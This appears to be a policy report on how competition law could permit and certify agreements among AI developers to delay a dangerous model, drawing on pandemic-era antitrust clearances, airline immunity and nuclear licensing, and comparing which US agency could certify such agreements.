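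### Permission first, review afterwards

The ACCC could move faster because it can grant interim authorisation before a final decision. The supermarket chain Coles applied for interim authorisation on Friday 20 March on behalf of itself, Woolworths, ALDI and Metcash. The ACCC granted it the following Monday and consulted the public afterwards.

The chains could coordinate their dealings with manufacturers, suppliers and transport companies, but could not agree on retail prices, according to the ACCC's *Supermarkets to work together to ensure grocery supply*. The ACCC then tightened the terms twice, replacing its first authorisation with a conditional one on 26 March and limiting the protection in June to work connected with certain government task forces and working groups. It issued its final decision on 3 September, so the full review still took 167 days.

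Herbert Smith Freehills (2020) counted 16 pandemic-related interim authorisations by 8 April. Suppliers of medical equipment received theirs on 25 March. Holding Redlich (2020) reports that they could share information, coordinate orders, decide which requests to fill first and tender jointly. A joint tender normally involves a joint price, so the ACCC did not exclude prices from every agreement. The banks' association also received interim authorisation for a plan to help small businesses, according to a headline beside Australian Competition Law's *ACCC authorises supermarkets to work together during COVID-19 pandemic*.

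An interim authorisation, while it lasts, protects companies much as a final one does. If the ACCC then refuses the application, the companies have to stop the conduct it covered. They should not become liable for what they did in the meantime, because the prohibitions did not apply to them then. But they could not safely carry out the rest of any contract that runs past the refusal.

Suppose A, B and C had interim authorisation from the first day of their 60-day delay, and the authority refused the full application on day 30. B could release its model the next day, but its customers would already have lost about half of the $100 million in the earlier example, and they could not recover it. The customers would bear most of the cost of a mistaken interim decision, which is a reason to keep the interim period short.

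### Letters and orders in Europe

The European Commission sent its first comfort letter in almost 20 years, according to Morgan Lewis' *COVID-19* (2020). The letter went to Medicines for Europe, a trade association, which had warned that hospitals could run short of sedatives and other intensive-care drugs. The Commission replied two days after the association's formal submission, although the two had already been in contact.

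Under the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020), manufacturers could forecast demand together, compare their capacity and stocks, and decide which factory should switch to which medicine. In normal times this could look much like dividing up production, so the Commission required them to admit any manufacturer that wanted to join, keep minutes of every meeting and send it copies of their agreements. Their trade association or an outside firm would collect company data and share it only in aggregated form. The Commission would provide a controlled forum for sensitive discussions the companies could not avoid. The letter did not cover discussions of prices, and the manufacturers agreed not to raise prices by more than their costs justified.

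The British government suspended part of its competition law instead. Under the Competition Act 1998, a minister can exclude agreements from the ban on anticompetitive agreements for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Supermarkets had asked whether they could cooperate, and on 19 March 2020 the government announced that they could, according to Bristows' *COVID-19* (2020). The minister signed the exclusion order at 1 pm on 27 March and put it before Parliament 90 minutes later. It took effect the next day.

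The UK Government's *Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* let shops and suppliers agree to ration particular groceries, offer a narrower range and close stores temporarily. They could also share staff and information about stocks, but not information about costs or prices. Companies did not need approval for an agreement, but they had to tell the government within 14 days who had agreed to what, and the government published a register. The order also protected agreements made before it took effect, as far back as 1 March, if companies gave notice in time.

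The British order came closest to permitting a delay agreement, because it let competitors agree to limit what they sold. But those limits rationed goods that were already scarce, whereas the 60-day agreement would withhold a model that B could sell to everyone who wanted it.

Similar orders covered health services and ferries across the Solent (Musgrave, *COVID-19*, 2020). An order for dairy produce followed at the end of April (UK Government, *The Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*, 2020). The government revoked the groceries order on 8 October 2020, then brought in a second groceries order that lasted from January to July 2021 (UK Government, *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*, 2020).

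### The Defense Production Act

The United States also has a standing statute for cooperation that the government requests. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 covers voluntary agreements between companies to help national defence. The president could originally give participants blanket immunity. In 1975 Congress replaced that immunity with a defence that companies can raise in court, according to the Congressional Research Service.

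Companies cannot start the process. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* requires these steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. The president can delegate the power to seek agreements to a Senate-confirmed official, usually called the sponsor.
2. The sponsor consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
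3. The sponsor announces each meeting to draft the agreement in the Federal Register at least seven days in advance, and chairs it. The Attorney General and the FTC chair, or their delegates, take part. Outsiders can comment in writing, and can attend unless the subject is one that agencies may discuss in private, such as military secrets.
4. The sponsor approves the agreement, certifies that it is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
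5. The Attorney General consults the FTC chair, then finds in writing that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor doing without one could reasonably achieve the purpose. The Attorney General publishes this finding.

Before any of these meetings, the sponsoring agency needs general rules for developing and carrying out agreements. FEMA already has such rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Under them, a sponsor starts with a written proposal that names the participants and gives the facts behind the finding of a threat. The head of the Antitrust Division carries out the Attorney General's part, according to a Federal Register notice.

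An agreement expires after five years unless the officials renew their certification and finding. Either the sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end it sooner, after consulting the other and the FTC chair. The companies then lose protection only for what they do afterwards.

A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The companies must keep minutes, transcripts and other records, and let the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC copy them. The companies must also be reasonably representative of their industry or a segment of it, which would make it harder for A, B and C to leave out smaller developers. The Attorney General and the FTC chair monitor whether the companies keep to the terms and whether competition suffers. The Attorney General also reports to Congress and the president every year.

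A company can use the defence in civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law or similar state law. It must prove that its conduct fell within the approved agreement, that it followed the rules, and that officials authorised and actively supervised the agreement. It loses the defence if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. The defence also covers the talks that lead to an agreement. During an emergency, companies have a similar defence against claims for breach of contract. This would help B if it had promised to deliver its new model to a business customer by a certain date.

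The July bill would make A, B and C prove their motives. Under section 708, they would mainly have to prove that they did what officials had approved, which is easier to show with documents. Section 708 would also require the Attorney General to consider whether a 30-day delay or a limited release would be enough, which the bill does not.

But the process was slow in 2020. President Trump delegated the power to the health and homeland security secretaries on 27 March. FEMA, part of the homeland security department, did not have its agreement on medical supplies in place until August, more than four months later. Under the five-year limit, the agreement could have run until August 2025 without renewal.

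The statute has a faster route after an event that damages or destroys critical infrastructure. If the president personally decides that an agreement is necessary, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation and some notices can come later. The Attorney General must still make the finding on less anticompetitive alternatives. A failed laboratory test would not qualify, because no infrastructure has been damaged yet.

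### Is section 708 available for AI?

Section 708 remains in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions without an expiry date. Most of the rest of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. A stopgap spending measure set that date (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026) and became law in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). A House bill would extend the expiring provisions to 2031 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Those provisions lapsed as recently as October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

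The current administration has used section 708 to seek more production. In June 2026 Trump made the required finding for munitions and gave the defence secretary the power to seek agreements, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. An earlier order directed the energy secretary to seek agreements on nuclear fuel. The FTC describes the section as a way to solve production and distribution problems that impair defence preparedness.

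An agreement to withhold something would be a different use of section 708, but the wording may allow it. Until 2009, section 708 agreements had to serve defence through preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress removed that phrase, so agreements now only have to "help provide for the national defense". Keeping enemies from getting a model that helps build biological weapons could fit those words. A plaintiff would point out that the section's title still refers to expanding production. The larger obstacle is probably political, because the administration that dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" would have to invite them to discuss an agreement.

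### What made the pandemic decisions fast

In 2020 officials could tell that the emergency was real without laboratory tests, because masks and groceries were familiar products and were obviously scarce. Health officials had asked the American distributors and the European manufacturers to help, so the competition authorities did not have to decide alone whether the cooperation was useful.

The authorities also did much of their checking after clearing the agreements. Antitrust Division lawyers regularly joined meetings about the distributors' work, and ACCC staff observed the supermarkets' meetings, according to the ACCC's *Supermarkets authorised to continue cooperating on COVID-19 response*. The clearances were short, which limited the harm from a mistake. Bans on sharing prices guarded against the most obvious danger, so officials had less to analyse before they answered.

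The authorities gave up some care to act this quickly. The Division acknowledged that its fast review was "necessarily less thorough" than usual, and it relied partly on the distributors' own account. The British government prepared no impact assessment for the groceries order. The ACCC changed its terms only three days after its first decision, which suggests that it had not settled the right conditions before giving approval.

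Some emergency permissions also lasted longer than planned. The ACCC first authorised Australia's supermarkets to cooperate until March 2021. They then asked for another year, and later asked to continue until December 2023. Both times, the ACCC gave them interim authorisation, which let them keep cooperating before it had completed a new review. This may have been reasonable because outbreaks continued, but the existing cooperation also made renewal easier to ask for.

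Harm to competition could also outlast the permission. Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) raised the concern that companies in concentrated markets would find it easier to coordinate after the crisis. This is hard to test because the pandemic changed demand, costs and prices at once. The same concern would apply to AI developers, whose safety staff could get used to calling their counterparts and learn a lot about rivals' launch plans.

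### If a model fails on Monday

Suppose A's model fails the biological weapons test on a Monday, before the three developers have signed anything, and B plans to release a comparable model on Friday. If the authorities worked as fast as they did in 2020, a European letter would arrive on Wednesday and an Australian interim authorisation on Thursday. The American letter would arrive on Saturday, a day after the release. An agreement under section 708 would take months.

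A decision on an AI safety agreement would probably take longer than the pandemic decisions. Officials would have to learn what the test measures, whether A ran it properly and whether B's model is comparable. The two competing companies would hold most of the evidence, and testing B's model could take several days.

B could postpone its release for those days without clearance, as long as it decided alone. B would be safer hearing about the danger from the government than from A. CAISI, for instance, could warn B about the risk without passing on A's plans. The medical distributors similarly sent sensitive information to FEMA instead of to one another.

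An authority could then grant interim permission for 14 days, forbid the companies from discussing prices or any launch dates beyond the delay itself, and send an official to every meeting. If it later decided that the delay was unjustified, B's customers would have lost about $23 million, assuming the $100 million loss builds up evenly over 60 days. That loss may be acceptable if it gives the authority time to check a serious warning. The authority would need to refuse automatic extensions, or the permission could easily last 60 days instead of 14.

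Section 708 also allows "plans of action", which set out how companies will carry out an existing agreement and could be cleared before any model fails. Officials could negotiate the main agreement over several months and add a plan for each new test. The statute's detailed rules for drafting meetings apply to agreements, so a plan might be quicker. But each plan needs its own certification and finding by the Attorney General, and someone would still have to tell the Attorney General within days whether the new test was sound.

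## How can a competition enforcer and a specialist agency share the decision?

Few agencies could judge both how dangerous an AI model is and whether its developers have a commercial motive for delaying it. Legislators have faced the same problem in aviation, nuclear power and health care, and have given the competition enforcer very different amounts of power:

| Enforcer's role | Example | Who decides |
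|---|---|---|
| It is told | National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody: filing is enough |
| It may comment | Airline alliances, 49 U.S.C. 41308–41309 | Transportation Department |
| It must be consulted, and its advice considered | Nuclear licences, section 105 of the Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear regulator |
| It must concur | Export Trading Company Act | Commerce Department, unless the Attorney General objects |
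| It decides after technical advice | Hospital mergers, UK Health and Social Care Act 2012 | Competition authority |

Under the British law, the health regulator advised the competition authority on how a merger would benefit patients, but the authority could reach its own view. In 2022, Parliament ended the authority's power to review most of these mergers.

Concurrence can be weak or strong. In export cases the Attorney General concurs by staying silent, whereas section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires a written finding.

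### How airlines get immunity

Many countries forbid foreigners to own their airlines, so an American carrier usually can't buy a European one. Instead, the two can form a joint venture in which they set fares and schedules together and often share revenue, whichever one flies the passenger. That would ordinarily be price-fixing, but the U.S. Transportation Department can exempt it from antitrust law.

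The department makes two decisions, the first of which is whether to approve the agreement. It must reject an agreement that substantially reduces competition, unless the agreement meets a serious transport need or achieves important public benefits that no materially less anticompetitive alternative could provide. These can include foreign policy benefits. Under the statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, opponents must prove that the agreement reduces competition and that such an alternative exists, while the airlines must prove the need or the benefits.

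The department's second decision is about immunity. Under the text published by GovInfo, if an agreement passes without relying on the exception for public benefits, the department may grant immunity only if the public interest requires it, and only as far as the airlines need it to proceed. If the department approves a harmful agreement because of its public benefits, it must grant immunity.

Under *49 USC 41309* (OpenJurist), the Attorney General gets written notice and a chance to comment. The Attorney General can also ask for a hearing, which the Transportation Department may refuse. By early 2019 the department had granted immunity 31 times and refused it three times, according to GAO's *International Air Alliances* (2019). In 2017, airlines with immunity in the three global alliances supplied about 75 per cent of the seats between the United States and Europe, and other airlines with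 immunity about 7 per cent.

### The Star Alliance dispute

In July 2008 Continental Airlines applied to join United, Lufthansa and other Star Alliance members that already had immunity. Continental, United, Lufthansa and Air Canada also wanted to share transatlantic revenue. By March 2009 Senator John Cornyn was complaining that the two departments had had enough time. He did so in a question to Varney, the nominee for head of the Antitrust Division, which is printed in her *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2009).

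The Transportation Department tentatively approved nearly everything on 7 April. The Justice Department then asked to be heard, which pushed the final order past its 31 May deadline, according to Business Travel News. In its comments of 26 June, the Department of Justice (2009) asked for a much narrower grant.

The departments disagreed first about which markets to examine for harm. The Transportation Department had examined whole regions and pairs of countries as well as pairs of cities. It counted connecting flights as competition, and thought that every route on which Continental and a partner both flew nonstop would keep adequate competition. The Justice Department treated nonstop travel as a separate market because many business travellers won't change planes to save money. Continental and its future partners had the only daily nonstop flights from New York to Copenhagen, Geneva, Lisbon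 and Stockholm. The Justice Department used 2008 fares on other Atlantic routes to estimate that nonstop passengers pay 15 per cent more when the number of nonstop carriers falls from two to one. It also objected to immunity for flights to Beijing, because United and Continental together had 57 per cent of the nonstop seats from the United States.

They also disagreed about whether the airlines needed immunity. The airlines said they would not go ahead without it because they feared lawsuits. The Justice Department answered that airlines in alliances without immunity already sold one another's seats and shared lounges and frequent-flyer schemes, and that every business would like to be free of antitrust suits. The developers should expect the same reply if they say they cannot run a common test without immunity. That reply would be harder to make about the clause that forces B to wait, because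 that clause carries a serious legal risk.

The Transportation Department issued its final order on 10 July, two weeks after the comments arrived. It granted immunity but excluded four transatlantic markets, four between the United States and Canada, and all routes to Beijing, according to AviationPros' *DOT Approves Star Alliance Plan to Add Continental, Establish Joint Venture*. Aviation Week's *US DOT 'not persuaded' by DOJ, grants ATI to CO/Star* said the order largely overruled the Justice Department, while FlightGlobal described it as an attempt to ease the Justice Department's concerns. Both descriptions are fair, because the Justice Department lost the argument over whether the alliance needed broad immunity but won exclusions on many of the routes where it had predicted harm. It had no veto but still changed the order, probably because it had named particular routes and quantified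 the harm.

### Did fares rise?

Later research has not settled who was right. William Gillespie and Oliver Richard, two of the Justice Department economists named on the 2009 comments, published a study of transatlantic fares in 2012. They found that nonstop passengers paid more on routes with fewer independent competitors, and that alliances could offer cheap connecting fares without immunity. In 2017 John Calzaretta, Yair Eilat and Mark Israel, economists at a consultancy that works for airlines, found that closer cooperation lowered connecting fares and found no evidence that it raised fares on overlapping nonstop routes. Each study supports the side its authors had worked for, although that doesn't make either study wrong.

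The Transportation Department was well placed to help because it receives annual reports from the airlines and had commissioned its own evaluation. In 2019, GAO recommended that the department publish what it learned about the effects of immunity. The department agreed to describe its monitoring but not to report on the effects.

### Two departments agree and still lose

The Transportation Department approved a joint venture between Delta and Aeromexico in 2016, on condition that the airlines give up 24 pairs of take-off and landing slots at Mexico City's main airport. It limited the venture's antitrust immunity to five years, then extended it while considering a renewal. Mexico's government later took slots from US airlines and banned all-cargo flights from the airport. In January 2024 the department proposed to end the immunity, and it gave fuller reasons in its *Supplemental Order to Show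 Cause* (2025).

This time the Justice Department agreed. It filed its first comment on 8 August 2025, according to AirlineGeeks' *DOJ Backs DOT Move Against Delta-Aeroméxico Immunity* (2025). The department argued that immunity is tolerable only where other airlines can enter the market freely, ch-aviation reports. The final order, issued in September, required the airlines to unwind the venture by 1 January. An appeals court suspended the order in November, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Order to Dissolve Delta, Aeromexico Pact Paused by Court* (2025), and struck it down on 20 August 2026.

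Judge Branch (2026) explained in *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation* that the department had not justified two departures from its past practice. First, it relied in 2025 on conditions at one airport with 21 per cent of the flights, although in 2016 it had studied the whole market between the United States and Mexico and 1,687 pairs of cities. Second, it insisted that Mexico comply with an "open skies" treaty at that airport, although it had approved two Japanese ventures without requiring open skies at Tokyo's Haneda airport.

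Judge Rosenbaum agreed only about Haneda. She thought an agency that has already studied a venture can concentrate on the problems it identified at the start. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Airline Joint Ventures and the Single Market Rule*, criticises the ruling on different grounds. Under American merger law, a merger that causes harm in any one market is unlawful regardless of gains elsewhere, and a joint venture can achieve by contract nearly everything a merger can.

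In 2009 the Transportation Department used its broad view of the market to play down the Justice Department's worries about single routes. In 2026, when the Transportation Department wanted to act on a single airport, the court held it to that broad view. The Justice Department's support made no difference because the court reviewed only the reasons in the order. The venture keeps its immunity for now, though the Transportation Department can issue a new order with a fuller analysis (DLA Piper, 2026).

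### Antitrust advice for a nuclear regulator

Nuclear licensing gave the Attorney General a more formal role. Small municipal and cooperative utilities feared that large power companies would keep for themselves the nuclear electricity that taxpayers had helped to develop. Congress therefore required in 1970 that an antitrust review take place before the Atomic Energy Commission licensed a commercial reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over this work in 1975.

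Under section 105c of the Atomic Energy Act, the regulator sent each application for a construction permit to the Attorney General, who had up to 180 days to give advice with reasons. The regulator published the advice. If the Attorney General saw a possible problem and recommended a hearing, the Justice Department could join it as a party. The regulator had to give the advice "due consideration" and then decide for itself whether the licence would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". If it would, the regulator could refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as requiring the applicant to sell a rival a share of the plant or carry the rival's electricity. The regulator could also weigh the region's need for power.

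NRC rules required utilities to file the antitrust information at least nine months before the rest of the application, so that the 180 days could pass while engineers were still preparing the safety case. An uncontested review therefore did not have to delay a plant.

A contested review could last a decade. The 180-day limit applied only to the Attorney General's advice, and the hearing that followed had no comparable limit. The hearing process for Alabama Power's Farley plant began in the early 1970s. The licensing board ruled in 1977, the year the first reactor began commercial operation, and an appeal board changed the remedy in 1981. Alabama Power had to offer a local cooperative part ownership, and a federal court upheld this requirement in *Alabama Power Co. v. NRC* (1982). The dispute did not stop construction, because a transitional rule let the regulator issue permits for older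 applications first and impose antitrust conditions later. The rule did not cover newer applicants, so they had a strong reason to accept conditions instead of fighting them.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended the review for new applications. The NRC had asked for the change, arguing that its reviews duplicated other agencies' work. Since 1996 the federal electricity regulator had required utilities to open their transmission lines to competitors, which dealt with much of what the small utilities had feared. Also, nobody had ordered a new American reactor since 1978, so Congress gave up little by ending the review.

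The duplication argument would be much weaker for AI. A nuclear licence never exempted a utility from antitrust law, so the Justice Department and private plaintiffs could still sue after 2005. If a certificate gave A, B and C immunity for the 60-day agreement, the review beforehand might be the only antitrust check on it.

### Should the enforcer have a veto?

The usual argument for a veto is capture, the tendency of a specialist agency to adopt the views of the industry it deals with every day. The Transportation Department granted 31 immunities and refused three, but that record doesn't prove capture, since the department attached conditions to some grants and airlines with weak cases may never have applied. An agency can also favour an agreement because it serves the agency's own mission. The department granted many of the immunities partly to persuade foreign governments to sign open-skies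 treaties. An AI safety agency would have a similar bias, because its staff would be employed to prevent dangerous models and might not look closely at an agreement that was supposed to do the same.

A second agency also catches mistakes. Suppose one agency approves 80 per cent of good agreements and 20 per cent of bad ones. If two equally accurate agencies must both approve, and their errors are unrelated, 4 per cent of bad agreements get through, but the share of good agreements that pass also falls, to 64 per cent. In practice both agencies would rely on evidence from the same three developers, so their errors would overlap and the second agency would catch fewer mistakes. Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends on which kind of mistake does more harm, and wrongly refusing an agreement that would have prevented a biological attack could be extremely harmful.

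That is also the main argument against a veto. The enforcer could block a delay because of what it costs customers, without having to answer for an attack that followed. If the two agencies disagree, they may leave the application undecided. If they approve an agreement that turns out to be a cartel, each can blame the other for agreeing. A veto can also make the reasons for a decision harder to find, because an agency that can block a decision can bargain over it in private. The Justice Department's objections to the Star Alliance were public and detailed, but it sent no written recommendation in the chlorine exporters' case.

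*Replacing Antitrust Exemptions for Transportation Industries* (Carstensen, 2011) proposes a "robust business review clearance" from the Antitrust Division in place of the transport exemptions, which would make one agency clearly responsible. If the 60-day agreement were handled this way, however, the Division would have to rule on evidence about biological weapons, and it would probably defer to whoever advised it.

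### Deadlines, reasons and a rule for disagreement

A veto does less damage if it expires, as the Attorney General's does after about 20 days in export cases. In the Star case, the Justice Department filed its comments 80 days after the tentative decision. Requiring the enforcer to raise its concerns before the specialist agency publishes a draft might reduce that delay. But if missing the deadline counts as consent, a busy enforcer may let an application through unread, or object only to gain time.

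A competition enforcer that only advises has more influence if the deciding agency must give written reasons. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the communications regulator to give the Attorney General's view "substantial weight" when local telephone companies applied to sell long-distance service. The regulator could still disagree, but it had to decide within 90 days and explain its decision. Under a similar rule for AI, a technical agency could overrule the Antitrust Division on the 60-day agreement, but a court and B's customers could examine its reasons.

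Congress could also let the enforcer take a disagreement to court. When a bank regulator approves a merger, the Justice Department usually has 30 days to sue, and a suit automatically suspends the merger unless the court orders otherwise. If Congress copied that rule unchanged, the enforcer could in effect veto a 60-day delay by suing, because the court would probably not rule before the danger had passed or the model was on sale. If the delay continued during the case, the developers would probably complete it before the court ruled. Congress could choose a rule in between, such as allowing the first 14 days over the enforcer's objection and requiring a named official to approve the rest.

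Dividing the questions between the agencies may be simpler. The technical agency could make the final decision on whether a model had reached the dangerous level. The Antitrust Division could have a veto limited to prices, customers, exchanges of commercial information and unfair treatment of a rival such as D. The length of the delay would remain contested, because 60 days might be the time needed to add safeguards or the time A needs to catch up with B.

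## Which US agency should certify AI safety agreements?

No US agency can currently certify safety agreements between AI developers, so Congress would have to choose or create one. If Congress wants certification, the easiest system to build is probably one in which the Commerce Department decides, CAISI advises it on the danger, and the Antitrust Division can block an agreement on competition grounds. Commerce already certifies export agreements in roughly this way, and CAISI already tests frontier models. But the president can dismiss the officials who would run this system, and members of the current administration have spoken against an antitrust waiver.

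Few of the 2026 proposals address the question directly. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect developers who send a notice, but nobody would certify the agreement. Four others concern the safety of models or the duties of their developers: the reported White House plan for a model regulator, the Senate talks on powers for the Commerce Secretary, Bernie Sanders's bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and Amodei's November outline. Each could create an office able to certify agreements, but none appears to include antitrust clearance.

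### Two questions for whoever certifies

Officials reviewing the 60-day agreement would have to decide whether it reduces a real AI risk and whether it restricts competition more than is needed to reduce that risk.

Answering the first question takes people who can tell whether A tested its model properly and whether the model's answers would help somebody make a weapon. Those people have to see the test and probably the model, and a leak of either could be dangerous. Their conclusion will still be partly a matter of judgement. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that limits tied to each company's level of risk would be ideal if the government ran them well, but warns that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves such limits more exposed to "government malice and/or incompetence". An official could more easily favour A over B if no measurement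 could prove the official wrong.

Answering the second question requires economists and lawyers who know how cartels behave. They would want A's launch calendar, B's sales forecasts and the emails about both. They would ask whether 30 days would be enough, whether B could meanwhile sell to vetted hospitals, and whether D could join on the same terms. They would still need technical advice on how long it takes to add safeguards.

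### Could any agency be independent of the president?

Independence is no longer the best argument for the FTC, as it would have been a few years ago. Five commissioners run the agency for seven-year terms, and by statute the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

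Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, with six justices holding that the limit on removal was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that officials may exercise such power only if the president can remove them at will. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners. The ruling left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

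Congress could not easily avoid this by creating a new AI commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission that exercises executive power from being removed without cause. Issuing a certificate that stops B's subscribers from suing would very likely count as exercising executive power. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", but an AI regulator would have no such tradition.

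Congress can still set voting rules, and the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority. If a certificate needed four votes out of five, and the president's party could hold only three seats, at least one member from outside that party would have to agree. But a president could fire the other two members and leave their seats empty. The remaining three would then be too few to grant A, B and C a certificate.

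Courts can review any agency's reasons, even if the president can fire its head, as the Delta and Aeromexico case showed. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons, with a right to challenge them, may therefore protect applicants and customers better than the choice of agency does.

The candidates differ more in other ways. The ratings here are rough judgements:

| Candidate | Knowledge of AI risks | Knowledge of markets | Handling of secrets | Speed | Likely bias |
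|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust Division | Low | High | Good for trade secrets | Months, or days in an emergency | Against limits on output |
| FTC | Low to medium | High | Good for trade secrets | Similar | Against limits on output |
| Commerce with CAISI | High | Medium | Good, including unreleased models | About 90 days under export rules | Towards American business |
| Energy or security agency | High for weapons | Low | Best | Months under section 708 | Towards its own needs as a customer |
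| New AI regulator | High, once staffed | Depends on hiring | Depends on design | Slow to set up | Towards the few companies it regulates |
| Supervised industry body | Highest | High, but self-interested | Risky between members | Fast | Towards its members |

### The Antitrust Division or the FTC

The Antitrust Division is the best candidate to answer the second question. It prosecutes cartels, handles trade secrets in every case, and already helps clear export agreements and Defense Production Act agreements. It deals with the whole economy, so AI developers would find it harder to capture than a regulator that oversaw only them. The July bill would send it the notices, and Carstensen wanted it to take over clearance from the transport agencies.

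The best objection to choosing an antitrust agency is that staff who investigate price-fixing would be judging tests for biological weapons risks. Its lawyers have also spent their careers treating agreements to hold back products as offences, and they learned from *Professional Engineers* to disregard arguments about safety. A new statute could change the legal test quickly, but it probably wouldn't change those habits as fast.

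The FTC has similar knowledge of markets and somewhat more experience with AI companies. It can order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting them of wrongdoing, and in 2024 it used this power to examine big technology companies' investments in AI developers. Latta's June amendment, unlike the July bill, gave the FTC a role.

Without its independence, the FTC would add little that the Antitrust Division lacks. Ferguson, its chairman, has defended its continuing role in antitrust, but the case for having two enforcers doesn't show that the FTC should certify AI agreements. The FTC has also entered a political argument about what AI systems should say. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that chatbots designed for "ideological objectives" could break consumer protection law.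 A developer whose chatbot's answers had angered the FTC might worry about how the agency would treat an unrelated safety agreement.

### The Commerce Department and CAISI

Commerce has run export certification since 1982, and CAISI gives it the technical staff that the export programme never needed. In June 2026, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI ran additional safety tests. A White House official said the government had not given the later release a "green light", because companies take part voluntarily and need no permission.

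That episode suggests CAISI could work quickly enough. If it could check both A's failed test and B's comparable model in two weeks, as it did there, more than six weeks of the 60-day delay would remain. But OpenAI wanted to release its models, so it had a reason to help CAISI finish. B would have the same reason if it disputed the delay, while A might prefer the tests to take longer.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The proposal would create a duty of care, not an antitrust exemption, but it could help with certification by giving Commerce a legal right to some of the evidence for the first question.

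CAISI's present weakness is the strongest argument against choosing Commerce. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of the government's standards institute took over temporarily. CAISI also relies on companies to let it test their models. If it advised against their agreement, the companies could become less cooperative, and the government might lose information about other dangers. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes putting a new agency in charge of supervision, partly to preserve CAISI's existing work.

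Commerce also regulates the companies that would apply. It imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the administration lifted them around the end of June after talks that included CAISI. A company waiting for Commerce to lift such controls would find it hard to refuse an official's suggestion that it join or leave a safety agreement. Congress could reduce this pressure, but not eliminate it, by requiring Commerce to publish every contact with applicants.

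### A security or energy agency

The Energy Department's laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons, so some of its scientists can judge whether a model reveals dangerous information, and they already work under strict secrecy. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the department. Other bills and programmes turn to security agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would amend the homeland security statute to require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle or shut them down. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover, with help from the homeland security department and the Pentagon. Neither the two bills nor Gold Eagle deals with antitrust.

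A department of this kind already has one route to antitrust protection, because its head could sponsor a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. This would require a willing president but no new certification law.

Secrecy makes these agencies well suited to the first question but poorly suited to the second, because D and B's customers can't object to an agreement they aren't allowed to read. Security agencies are also customers of AI companies. OpenAI has an agreement with the Pentagon, and the Energy Department leads a programme to use AI in scientific research, with more than $5 billion from federal agencies. An agency that relied on B's next model might oppose a delay for that reason alone, or support one that let the government keep using the model while everyone else waited.

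### A new AI regulator

A new regulator could employ people to answer both questions and have the power to demand evidence from companies. The most ambitious version is the Sanders bill, which is about policing the industry. It would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). If the ban passed, developers would have less need for some delay agreements, but they might still want to delay a model that is far below superintelligence but could help with a biological weapon.

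Congress has several plans for overseeing AI developers and could attach certification to whichever one it passes. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. They had circulated an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) describes a blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published that same week.

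AI companies could capture a new regulator, because its staff would see the same handful of companies every week and would probably have worked for some of them. Congress could limit the damage by leaving the competition question with the Antitrust Division. A new regulator would also need considerable time to recruit staff and write procedures, and until then Commerce or another body would have to decide urgent cases.

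### A supervised industry body

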